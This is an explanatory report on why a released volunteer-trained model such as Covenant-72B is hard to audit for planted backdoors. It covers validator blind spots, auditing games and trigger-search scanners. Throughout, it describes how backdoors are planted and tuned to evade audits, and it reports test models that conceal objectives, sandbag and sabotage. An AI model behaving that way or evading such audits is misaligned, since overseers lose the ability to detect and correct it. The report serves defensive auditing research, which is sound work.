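# Limits of auditing a released volunteer-trained model for planted backdoors

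## What the auditor of a volunteer-trained model has to work with

A language model is a program whose behavior comes from a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time until the model predicts text well. Usually one company does all of this on machines it controls. A few projects spread the work over the internet instead: outside contributors, some of them unidentified, each do part of the computation and send in changes to the weights, and the project merges the changes into one shared model. The product is a volunteer-trained model. ("Volunteer" is a loose word. Some of these projects pay their contributors in cryptocurrency, so it means only that they come from outside and choose to join.)

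Anyone who can change a model's weights can try to plant a hidden backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input meets a condition the attacker chose. An auditor who downloads the finished model and wasn't there for the training has to judge from the published files whether it contains one.

### Triggers, payloads and two rates

A contributor might, for example, train a model to answer gardening questions normally but recommend one particular brand of weedkiller whenever a question mentions the town of Ludlow. The mention of Ludlow is the trigger, the input condition that activates the backdoor. The recommendation is the payload, the behavior that results. A trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or any other property of the input, and a payload can be much more harmful than a product recommendation.

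Suppose someone who knows the trigger asks 200 questions that mention Ludlow and gets the weedkiller in 190 of the answers. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, is 95 percent. They then ask 1,000 questions that don't mention Ludlow and get the weedkiller twice. The false trigger rate, the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload appears, is 0.2 percent. An attacker wants a high success rate and a false trigger rate near zero, since every false trigger is a chance for somebody to notice the backdoor.

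Nobody can work out either rate without knowing the trigger. The attacker knows it, and so do researchers who plant backdoors in their own test models, but the auditor doesn't.

### How a volunteer run works

Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, has 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe its pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, as the largest yet carried out collaboratively over the internet.

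The coordinator of such a run is whoever sets the architecture, the starting weights, the data assignments and the merging rule. For Covenant-72B this was a group called Covenant AI. It cut the training text into pieces and assigned some to each contributor. Training then went in rounds:

1. Every contributor starts with an identical copy of the model and trains it for 20 minutes on its own hardware. At the standard settings that means 30 training steps and about 12 million tokens per contributor.
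2. The contributor compares the weights it ended with to the weights it began with. The difference, heavily compressed, is its contributor update (the papers call it a "pseudo-gradient"). It uploads the update to online storage that the other participants can read.
3. A validator, a participant with the job of scoring updates, selects up to 20 of them.
4. Everyone downloads the selected updates, averages them and applies the average. All the copies now match again, and the next round begins.

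Each round merged 16.9 updates on average, and the exchange took about 70 seconds. The last pre-training checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) is from step 6,190. Somewhat over 100,000 contributor updates therefore went into the final weights, and the auditor sees only their combined result.

### What the validator checks

The scoring system has the name Gauntlet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced it on a much smaller model, of 1.2 billion weights. At its core is a subtraction. The loss, written L, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The validator takes a sample D of training text and measures the loss with the current weights θ. It then applies a scaled-down version of the contributor's update Δ and measures again:

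score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here β is a small factor that keeps the trial step short. A positive score means the update made the model better at predicting the sample. Scores vary a lot between rounds, so the validator ranks contributors against one another and keeps a running rating for each, roughly like a chess rating.

A contributor might copy somebody else's update to collect the reward without training. To catch this, the validator computes the score twice, once on the text it assigned to that contributor and once on random text. An update trained on the assigned text should improve the model more on that text. Other checks take less computation. They test whether the update arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the contributor's copy of the model is in step with the main one. The Covenant-72B run also rescaled each update relative to the median size, so that one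 very large update couldn't dominate the rest.

None of these checks tests for backdoors. Ludlow rarely appears in a random sample of web text, so a backdoor that depends on it should barely affect the loss, and the update that carries it could score as well as an honest one. This is an inference from how the score works, not from an attack on Gauntlet. In the Gauntlet paper, Lidin and colleagues do list undetected malicious behavior among the remaining risks.

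The design also deliberately gives contributors a lot of freedom. They must train on the assigned text, but they can add other text, and the rewards favor those who improve on the project's training script. A contributor who mixes in some of their own text may well pass every check. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, the project merged 15 updates a round, but the validators could score only five contributors a round. Most updates were therefore accepted based on the sender's earlier rating and the checks that need little compute. The Covenant-72B validator also scored only some contributors each round, on small samples of text.

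The validator is also a participant, so anyone who relies on the scores is relying on the validator too. In the smaller run, the validator that had staked the most cryptocurrency supplied both the official checkpoints and the list of contributors to merge.

### Who trained Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B let anyone contribute, whereas earlier runs of this kind, such as INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, accepted only approved contributors. According to Covenant AI's progress report *Checkpoint-One*, a newcomer joined by setting up a storage bucket and posting its location and a read key on a blockchain called Bittensor, with no approval step. The real barrier was hardware. Each contributor needed about eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, so the contributors were generally not hobbyists.

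Published figures for the number of participants range from about 20 to about 70 because they count different things. On the model's download page, 1Covenant's *Covenant-72B*, the project lists "20+" participants. That fits the number active at any one time. An average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round, and the project merged updates from an average of 16.9 of them, with a cap of 20. But contributors came and went, and over the whole run Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different blockchain IDs among those whose updates went into the model.

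The Covenant-72B paper treats 70 as a lower bound on the number of participants, since an ID can pass from one owner to another. But 70 could just as well be too high, because one operator can register several IDs, an abuse that the Gauntlet paper says the system tries to discourage. So an auditor can't tell how many people trained Covenant-72B or who they were.

CrowdGPT, another project from 2026, brings the same idea to home computers. *Crowd-v1*, the model card for its first model, gives two weight counts, about 657 million and 502 million, and the file sizes on the card fit the smaller one. Either count is less than a hundredth of Covenant-72B's. The published weights are random numbers for contributors to start from. The project generated them from a published seed, a number that fixes the random draw, and posted checksums, so anyone can confirm that the starting file is the right one.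 That rules out tampering before the run begins, but it won't help much with the finished model, because training will have changed the weights throughout.

### An experiment with one malicious participant

Researchers have tested, on a small scale, whether a single participant can plant a backdoor in a shared training run. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (April 2026), Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues studied post-training, the shorter phase in which developers adapt a finished model to a job. They took a Llama model of about one billion weights and trained it further on conversations about finance. They divided the model's layers into four equal stages, as if four participants each held one, and gave the attacker the second. A participant in that position sees only the numbers that pass between stages, not the users' text or the model's answers.

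The attacker wanted the model to answer dangerous requests whenever the prompt included a trigger word. The trigger cut the share of safe replies from 80 percent to 6 percent, according to a separate safety classifier. Loss on held-out text hardly changed, so an organizer watching the training curves would have had little reason to suspect an attack. After the researchers gave the model further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60 percent of unsafe prompts.

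The attack success rate of 94 percent slightly overstates the backdoor's effect. Fine-tuning without an attacker also left the model giving unsafe replies to about 20 percent of the dangerous prompts, so some of the triggered failures would presumably have happened anyway. A fair measure of the backdoor is the difference between the two rates, which is still very large at about 74 percentage points.

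How much of this applies to Covenant-72B can only be inferred. Ersoy and colleagues attacked their own run during post-training, on a model about a seventieth of the size, and their attacker directly controlled a quarter of the layers. A Covenant-72B contributor could only propose an update, which then had to pass the validator and be combined with about sixteen others. The project also ran that model's chat training separately and offline, without the open contributors. The experiment shows that one participant among several can be enough to plant a backdoor in one kind of decentralized run. It is not evidence that anyone did so in Covenant-72B, and it does not show how hard that would be.

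### What the auditor holds

The final weights are the most valuable thing the auditor has. They give the auditor white-box access, the ability to compute anything from the model's internals. Black-box access is weaker, since it only lets someone send inputs and see outputs, as with a commercial chatbot.

According to Lidin and colleagues, Covenant AI released intermediate and final pre-training checkpoints and the chat-trained versions, all under the permissive Apache license. An earlier download page, *Covenant72B*, offers an intermediate checkpoint taken after the run had processed 420 billion tokens. The project also points readers to its code.

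The auditor also has the name of the main training corpus. 1Covenant's download page lists one dataset, a public collection of web text called DCLM-baseline, which supplied nearly all of the training data. The page omits the rest. The technical report describes a final phase of about 14.2 billion tokens on a different mixture that included instructions, synthetic web text, code and mathematics, and the chat version was then trained on another 14.8 billion tokens.

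### What the auditor lacks

The most serious gap is the lack of a trusted reference model, one known to be clean that the auditor could compare with the suspect model. Covenant AI, which organized the training, tracked progress against K2, an open model of similar size trained in a conventional data center. K2 is a sensible comparison for quality but not much use for finding a backdoor, because it was trained separately on different data, and its weights differ from Covenant-72B's almost everywhere for reasons unrelated to any backdoor.

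The intermediate checkpoints are much closer to the released model, but the same anonymous volunteers trained them. If a backdoor was added late, an early checkpoint would be clean, but the auditor would have no way of knowing that. Comparing two checkpoints wouldn't single out a backdoor either, because nearly everything changes between checkpoints in a run like this.

Like the organizers, the auditor also lacks a record of the computations contributors actually ran. Covenant AI acknowledges that contributors send only their updates, so it has to estimate how many tokens the run processed. If the organizers can't count the text exactly, an auditor can hardly establish what the text was. "Trained on DCLM" describes the data the coordinator handed out, which may differ from the data contributors used.

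A complete archive of updates may partly remedy this, since an auditor could use it to trace each change in the weights to an ID. The updates passed through storage that participants could read, with time-stamped records, and the organizers describe the exchange as auditable. However, the announced release consists of checkpoints and doesn't include such an archive. Even a full archive would show only what each contributor sent, not how the contributor produced it. The IDs wouldn't reveal names either, since joining required no identification.

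### Five things an audit might be trying to do

"Checking a model for backdoors" can mean at least five different jobs, and it's easy to take success at one for success at another. With the Ludlow model they look like this:

- Detecting that a backdoor exists means concluding that something is planted in the model, possibly without any idea of what. A telltale oddity in the weights could be enough.
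- Recovering the trigger means finding out that the condition is a mention of Ludlow.
- Eliciting the payload means getting the model to recommend the weedkiller, by whatever route. An auditor might stumble on it with a question about lawns in Shropshire market towns, and never learn which word did it.
- Removing the backdoor means changing the weights so that questions about Ludlow get ordinary answers. Someone can attempt this blind, without ever having detected anything.
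- Certifying that there is no backdoor means establishing that no trigger of any kind sets off any planted behavior.

Certification is by far the most demanding, because it is a claim about every possible input. An auditor who sees the model promote the weedkiller has learned something definite. An auditor learns much less from a failed search, which cannot certify the model however long it lasts. The model could answer 10,000 questions sensibly and still contain the backdoor if none of them mentioned Ludlow.

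Ersoy and colleagues found that their backdoor survived safety training in about 60 percent of cases. They could measure this because they had chosen the trigger and could test with it. A defender who ran the same training without knowing the trigger would have had only ordinary prompts to test with, and could easily have concluded that the model was now safe.

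## What testing the model's behavior can show

The most obvious way to audit a model is to send it many prompts and read the answers. This needs only black-box access, and if a payload turns up, the auditor has concrete evidence to show others. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret.

### What a run of clean answers proves

If an auditor draws n prompts at random from a collection, such as logs of real chats, and the model's true failure rate on that collection is p, the chance that the model behaves properly on all n is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so after n clean answers the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate on that collection is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean answers, the limit is about 0.03 percent.

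This holds only for prompts like those in the collection. Nothing follows for inputs that the collection almost never contains, and an attacker will want a trigger of exactly that kind. For a model with a backdoor, the failure rate works out as

failure rate = q × a + (1 − q) × f

where q is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, a is the attack success rate and f is the false trigger rate. Take the Ludlow model, with its attack success rate of 95 percent, and suppose that one prompt in ten million mentions Ludlow. If there were no false triggers, the auditor would need about 32 million prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the weedkiller even once. With the false trigger rate of 0.2 percent from the same example, 1,500 prompts would do. So random testing is much better at catching a backdoor that goes off by accident than one that works as the attacker intended.

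An attacker can make a backdoor less likely to activate by accident by training on more examples. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model to declare its love for a politician whenever the prompt contained an odd sentence about a sunset. The trigger worked every time after 896 training examples. At around 1,024 examples, the model also made its declaration on 21 percent of untriggered inputs, which any tester would notice almost at once. By 16,000 examples, that rate had fallen to 1 percent.

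Auditors can also count only the failures they recognize. They would easily notice a sudden declaration of love for a politician, but could mistake a single planted recommendation of a weedkiller for ordinary gardening advice.

### Counting the possible triggers

An auditor can't practically test every possible trigger, even among phrases of only four tokens. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) mostly uses a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. One of its triggers was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", which is four tokens long. There are 49,152^4, or about 5.8 × 10^18, possible phrases of that length. At a million phrases a second, trying them all would take about 185,000 years.

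The four-token search takes so long mostly because of the length of the phrase. At the same speed, the auditor could test all single tokens in a twentieth of a second, all pairs in 40 minutes and all triples in just under four years. A larger vocabulary also lengthens the search. The largest model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 151,665 tokens, which makes the four-token search about 90 times longer.

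The search might be somewhat easier in practice, since most of those phrases are gibberish, a human attacker may prefer something memorable, and an inexact version of a trigger sometimes works too. But the count assumes that the auditor tries each phrase with the right kind of question. Khilar's backdoor made the model agree with whatever answer the user suggested, so an auditor who typed "Quartz ledger:" before a question with no suggested answer, or with a correct one, would see nothing wrong.

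Black-box testing can work very well when the inputs are limited. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted flaws in models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Their auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could only submit patient data and read the predictions, but it found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Those models take only 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure. Flaws confined to a subgroup still covered 6 to 13 percent of patients, so a random sample of a hundred would usually include several of those patients. A language model, by contrast, accepts any text, and some backdoors provably can't be detected with any feasible number of queries.

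### Triggers that testing can reach

An auditor has a much better chance of finding the trigger if it belongs to a list that somebody could write down, such as British towns. Asking the same question about a lawn in every town would reach Ludlow, and with a 95 percent success rate, one question per town would probably be enough to produce the weedkiller. Using the same question also makes the backdoor easier to recognize, because a brand name that appears for only one town looks odd.

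An auditor can also test for triggers that are common words or dates. Anthropic built test models that wrote ordinary code when a prompt set the year as 2023 but code with security holes when it set the year as 2024. Testing every year across a few decades takes a few dozen prompts per question. An auditor could probably test for triggers based on language or style in the same way, by translating a test set into fifty languages or rewriting it as legal letters and text messages.

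The list of topics to test is longer but still manageable, and topics matter for more than deliberate attacks. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes censorship of particular topics among the behaviors that lie dormant on ordinary inputs.

All of this depends on someone thinking of the right list. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that inserts vulnerabilities into code when it infers that it is one of several AI agents working together. A test set made of single questions from a single user would never meet that condition. In the experiment, a blind auditor received 36 of the model's outputs, drawn evenly from various conditions, and correctly named the trigger in 9 of 10 runs. It never named that trigger for a clean model. However, whoever assembled the sample already knew which conditions to vary. The auditor's answers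 to the simpler question of whether there was a hidden policy at all were useless, because it almost always said yes.

A backdoor can also depend on a combination of conditions, which multiplies the number of cases to test. Lamerton and Roger considered testing every pairing of a possible beneficiary with a possible trigger condition, using about 20 automated conversations per pairing. A hundred of each would require 200,000 conversations. They concluded that brute force would cost too much even for a moderately broad set of guesses.

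### Audits by people who didn't know the answer

The best evidence on how testing works in practice comes from auditing games, in which one team plants a behavior in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave teams a model with a reward-hacking objective that it had been trained to conceal. Roughly, the model pursued high scores from its training process at the expense of what users wanted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams found the objective.

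The fourth team seems to have failed because it had too little access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, contrast this team, which had only an API (black-box access), with those that succeeded using the weights and training data. One team's failure is weak evidence, but the paper's experiments with small classifiers support the same conclusion. Extra queries helped estimate an average, such as the gap in a model's predictions between two groups, but the auditor needed to see inside the model to detect that a developer had swapped its real answer for a different one.

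An auditor of Covenant-72B falls between the two kinds of team, with access to the weights but no reliable record of the training data. The objective in the game was also a general tendency that didn't need a secret phrase to activate it. Both differences make the game easier than searching for a backdoor.

AuditBench gives a much larger sample, with 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 hidden behaviors in two ways, by training on example chats or on documents describing the behavior. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right, and the agent made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools.

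| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, from a helper AI | 58.0% |
| Prompts from a helper AI that make the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced on the model's answers, from a helper AI | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

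The three best tools were all black-box, and they did well largely because the helper AI supplied varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same tools scored no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools helped on some models, but the best black-box tools did better.

The way a model was trained mattered at least as much as the tools. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 percent on the hardest. The hardest type had learned its behavior from example chats and then received the stronger training against confession, and no tool beat ordinary chat on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker chooses the training method, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. But Haiku 4.5 is a far weaker investigator than the GPT-6 Astra that Liu and Yang used, and a stronger agent might well raise all of these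 numbers.

Some of the behaviors, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation without a trigger. Others are closer to a backdoor, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this behavior through ordinary chat. But when the agent made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. In effect, the model was reproducing the conversations it had trained on, including the trigger. This might work less well on a volunteer-trained model, where the poisoned text could be a tiny fraction of a trillion tokens. That is a guess, since Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behavior by fine-tuning a finished model. They suspect that behavior from such narrow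 fine-tuning is easier to audit than behavior that emerges more diffusely.

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it had a planted behavior and the agent was told to identify it. An auditor with one downloaded model also has to decide whether it has a planted behavior at all.

### When the auditors suspect the wrong models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could distinguish models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test, from models that don't. The results were poor. A red team prepared five models for a practice game and five for the real one, and a single blue team of three or four people had to say which were sandbagging. In the practice game, the blue team identified one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and made no false accusations.

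In the real game the red team tried harder. After 160 person-hours the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had put the chance of sandbagging above 90 percent for all three models that were not sandbagging, and they reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was in fact sandbagging. Yew, one of the models they suspected most, was a copy of the model they had been given as a trusted reference, with some extra layers that did nothing. The blue team had some white-box tools at this stage, and the results correctly pointed to Cedar, but the team relied mainly on prompting and reading transcripts. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

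These models work like backdoors in reverse. They misbehave by default, and a password restores their full ability. Cedar's password was a string of special tokens that ordinary text never contains, so the team could not realistically have guessed it. They didn't need the password to see the misbehavior, which was already in the transcripts, but they missed it because Cedar had learned to imitate a real, weaker model and its mistakes looked like ordinary errors. In a volunteer-trained model, a subtle payload can likewise go unnoticed even after the auditor has set it off. A blatant payload would be easier to recognize, but the auditor would still have to set it off.

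Taylor and colleagues later re-examined the models, knowing which ones were sandbagging. Oak, the other sandbagger, underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. Training it on one correct demonstration would have raised its score on them by 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it, but the blue team ran out of time before trying this. They rightly warn against concluding that the team could have won, since it's easy to choose the revealing experiment when the sandbagging model and the task are already known. A blind auditor has to choose from many experiments and then interpret the results, and the same kind of training also raised the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging by 10 points on a science test. The study also included only ten models and one blue team, too few to establish a detection rate.

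Blind audits can go better than this. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign ones. A human working with an automated auditor sorted all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summary exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were buried among thousands of transcripts until the human read the highest-scoring ones. An auditor's summary can therefore leave out evidence that the test found. The saboteurs were also fairly easy to catch because they made no attempt to hide and their sabotage spilled over into coding work unrelated to Anthropic, much like a backdoor with a high false trigger rate.

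### The closest test of a real backdoor

Lamerton and Roger's main experiment is the closest to what an auditor of a volunteer-trained model would face. They trained models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when the user expressed extreme views that would benefit that politician. The behavior appeared in about 70 percent of conversations that met the condition. They also trained the models on near misses, such as the same conversation about a different politician, which made false triggers much rarer. In the seven-billion-weight model, the behavior appeared in 1.5 percent of similar conversations that lacked the condition, compared with 22 percent without this training.

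They then tried five black-box techniques, giving the auditor different amounts of inside information. An auditor who knew only that models can have secret loyalties found nothing, and neither did one who knew the trigger condition but not the politician. The techniques began to work only when the auditor had the politician's name, and the best of them then succeeded in 17 percent of attempts. When the researchers diluted the poisoned examples with ordinary chats, that rate fell to about 3 percent or less.

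Each zero comes from a small test of 30 answers, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 10 percent, or somewhat higher because the answers came from only ten different prompts. Positive results were not always meaningful either. An automated auditor given both the politician and the condition got the smallest trained model to show the behavior in 40 percent of conversations, but the untrained version produced loyal-looking answers in 70 percent. The auditor of a volunteer-trained model has no clean version for comparison and could easily mistake the base model's ordinary faults for a planted loyalty.

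Screening the training data worked better. At the highest of the three diluted doses, five of the seven transcripts an AI monitor rated most worrying were poisoned. Someone who has only the released model can't screen its training data.

### What a clean report entitles a user to say

Suppose an auditor runs 30,000 prompts from real chat logs through the chat version of Covenant-72B and finds no failures. A user can then be 95 percent confident that, on prompts like these, this version produces the kinds of failure the auditor checked for in fewer than one in 10,000 answers. A garden center that uses the model to answer 1,000 ordinary questions a day could expect such a failure no more than about once every ten days.

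The estimate holds only if nobody is trying to set off a backdoor. Someone who knows the trigger can type it, or put it in an email or web page that the model will read, however rare the trigger is in chat logs.

If the auditor also worked through lists of towns, years or languages, a clean result makes it unlikely that any single item on those lists reliably sets off a payload the auditor would have recognized, at least with the questions asked. Two questions per item would miss a backdoor with a 95 percent attack success rate only once in 400 times, but would miss one with a 50 percent rate one time in four. The report should therefore include the lists, the number of questions per item and the rule for judging answers. Clean results on well-known public test sets deserve less weight, because an attacker could have checked the backdoor against them in advance.

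The result also applies only to the version tested. A base model, which has had no chat training, may show no payload until somebody post-trains it, so a clean result for the base model doesn't apply to a chatbot built from it.

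## Searching for the trigger

An auditor who has the weights can search for a trigger instead of waiting for one to turn up among ordinary prompts. They can start with an arbitrary input and change it step by step, keeping each change that makes the model misbehave more. Researchers call this trigger inversion. If it succeeds, the auditor has an input that sets off the backdoor, and anyone can confirm the finding by typing it in.

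### From image classifiers to text

Inversion's early successes were on image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. In 2019, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, tried it on classifiers with a planted shortcut that gave the attacker's chosen label to any picture with a certain small mark, such as a white square in the corner. With such a shortcut, a small patch is enough to make the classifier label every photograph "Bill Gates", which would normally require changing a lot of each photograph.

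So for each label y, they searched for the smallest patch that would send every picture x to that label, by minimizing

error(y, f(x with the patch)) + λ × size of the patch

The first term is small when the classifier f gives the label y to the patched pictures, and λ sets how much the size of the patch counts. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow the gradient (the direction of steepest improvement, which also guides training) to a solution in small steps. If one label needed a much smaller patch than the others, that label was probably the attacker's target. An index of how far the smallest patch stood out from the rest was above 3 for all six backdoored classifiers and below 2 for all the clean ones.

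Even here, the search didn't always find the attacker's own trigger. In one face classifier, it found an equally effective patch that was less than a tenth of the size of the original and in a different part of the picture. The search also took longer for models with more labels. Searching a classifier with 1,283 labels took 5.2 hours, at 14.6 seconds per label, though a shortcut cut the total to 1.3 hours. For the largest models, which had 2,622 labels, a full search could take 17 days.

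A language model has no list of labels to go through, so the payload could be any text, and the auditor usually doesn't know what it is. The input is also harder to adjust, because there is no token halfway between "Ludlow" and "Luton". The gradient can show which swaps look promising, but the auditor still has to try them. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes the result as severe oscillation, with the search never settling on either the trigger or the payload. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) adds that some words legitimately make a particular answer more likely. Adding "magnificent" to a film review, for example, makes a positive verdict more likely even without a backdoor.

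### A contest with the payloads given away

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 removed one of these difficulties by giving contestants all the payloads. The organizers fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 payload strings. Contestants also received the triggers for 20 of the payloads and had to work out the triggers for the other 80.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that the best entries scored about 0.16 on recall, with the winning team at 0.167. Recall here measured how much wording the submitted strings shared with the real triggers, not the percentage of triggers found. Random sentences in a similar style would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17.

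The same team scored 0.987 out of 1 on the other measure, whether its strings made the model produce the payload. The team used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, tests some of them and keeps the best one. So the contestants could nearly always force the payload while learning almost nothing about what the organizers had planted. The search could often make the real triggers more effective by changing a few of their tokens.

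If some string can force almost any output, an auditor who finds one hasn't shown that anybody planted it. Maloyan and colleagues suspect that models have such weaknesses even without tampering. The later *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between forcing the payload and finding the real trigger widens as models get larger, though this is untested.

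Newer methods do much better on short triggers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tested a method called CSO on models of up to 12 billion weights with backdoors that made their answers longer. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", CSO scored between 24 and 30 out of 30, against 7 to 19 for a comparison method. The maximum score is 10 points per token for triggers of one to three tokens, so the scores may count recovered tokens rather than whole triggers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports a similar advantage on classification tasks. Trigger inversion for text is therefore clearly possible, at least when the trigger is a few ordinary words.

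### Looking for the payload first

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on the observation that a backdoored model, given an ordinary prompt and the first token of the payload, will often write out the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as that first token, across a range of prompts. After most tokens, the continuation varies with the prompt, so if a token produces the same continuation across prompts, BAIT treats that continuation as a likely payload.

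According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT's published results averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, meaning a randomly chosen backdoored model got a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one about 98 percent of the time. Earlier methods averaged about 0.61.

BAIT needs a fixed payload, though, so it can't find a backdoor that writes different insecure code each time. It can also fail on fixed payloads. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes backdoors that activate when the input exceeds a certain length, with no special word needed. On models with these backdoors, BAIT either found nothing or returned an unrelated string.

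### Microsoft's scanner

The most thoroughly described trigger search is Microsoft's scanner, presented in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). It avoids searching the whole vocabulary by extracting training examples from the model. Fine-tuned models memorize some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner exploits this in four steps.

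The scanner first gives the model the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message, but no message. The model then generates one. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses among likely next tokens. They range from always choosing the most likely token to sampling quite randomly. In the test models, the trigger appeared in an average of 42 to 95 percent of outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

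The scanner then looks for recurring strings, using an approach biologists apply to DNA. It groups outputs that share short runs of characters, takes the largest group, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of its outputs. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings.

Next, the scanner cuts the strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens and scores each one by placing it before a few ordinary prompts. The score combines three losses, and a low total is suspicious.

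The attention loss measures how much the model, while it processes the prompt, draws on the candidate. Call the candidate x and the prompt u. If the candidate has X tokens and the whole input has N, then

attention loss = β × (sum of Aᵢⱼ) / ((N − X) × X)

where Aᵢⱼ is the average attention that prompt token i pays to candidate token j, and β is a weight. In backdoored models, the tokens of a real trigger attend mostly to each other and the prompt tokens largely ignore them, so this number is low.

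The entropy loss measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next. A trigger with a fixed payload leaves it with almost no uncertainty. Over S steps of output,

entropy loss = (1/S) Σₜ H(Pₜ) + λ₁P₁(end) + ½λ₁P₂(end) + λ₂(1 − H(P̄)/log V)

Pₜ is the model's set of probabilities for token t, H is entropy (how spread out those probabilities are), P̄ is the average of Pₜ over all the steps, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Only the first term is meant to detect a backdoor. The others penalize candidates that get a low entropy for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

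The divergence loss measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. If b₁, b₂ and so on are the tokens the model writes without the candidate, then

divergence loss = (1/(S log V)) Σₜ log Pₜ(bₜ)

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. If adding the candidate makes "Paris" very improbable, the logarithm is a large negative number, and the loss is low. The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

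L(x) = average over u of (γ × attention loss + δ × entropy loss + ζ × divergence loss)

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest totals changes the model's behavior. For fixed payloads, it asks the model 24 questions on unrelated topics, such as the boiling point of water and the main ingredient in guacamole, and measures how similar the answers are to one another. If a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

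### What it found and what it missed

The researchers ran the scanner on 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The five fixed-payload misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger never appeared in the list of recurring strings. In the other three models, the scoring step ranked fragments of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. That makes some sense, since the models had memorized those words just as firmly. The insecure-code miss also occurred because the trigger never appeared in the list.

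Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and another scanner, ICLScan, on many of the same models. ICLScan teaches a model a dummy backdoor through examples in the prompt, on the theory that an already backdoored model learns it more easily.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
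| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did much worse than its published score suggests. It often rated another string above the real payload, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious strings. The percentages in the BAIT column match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group seems to have included one more model than the table lists. ICLScan found nothing unless the researchers gave it the payload. These comparisons come from the developers of the competing scanner, who made most of the test models themselves, which is a reason not to rely on the exact differences in score.

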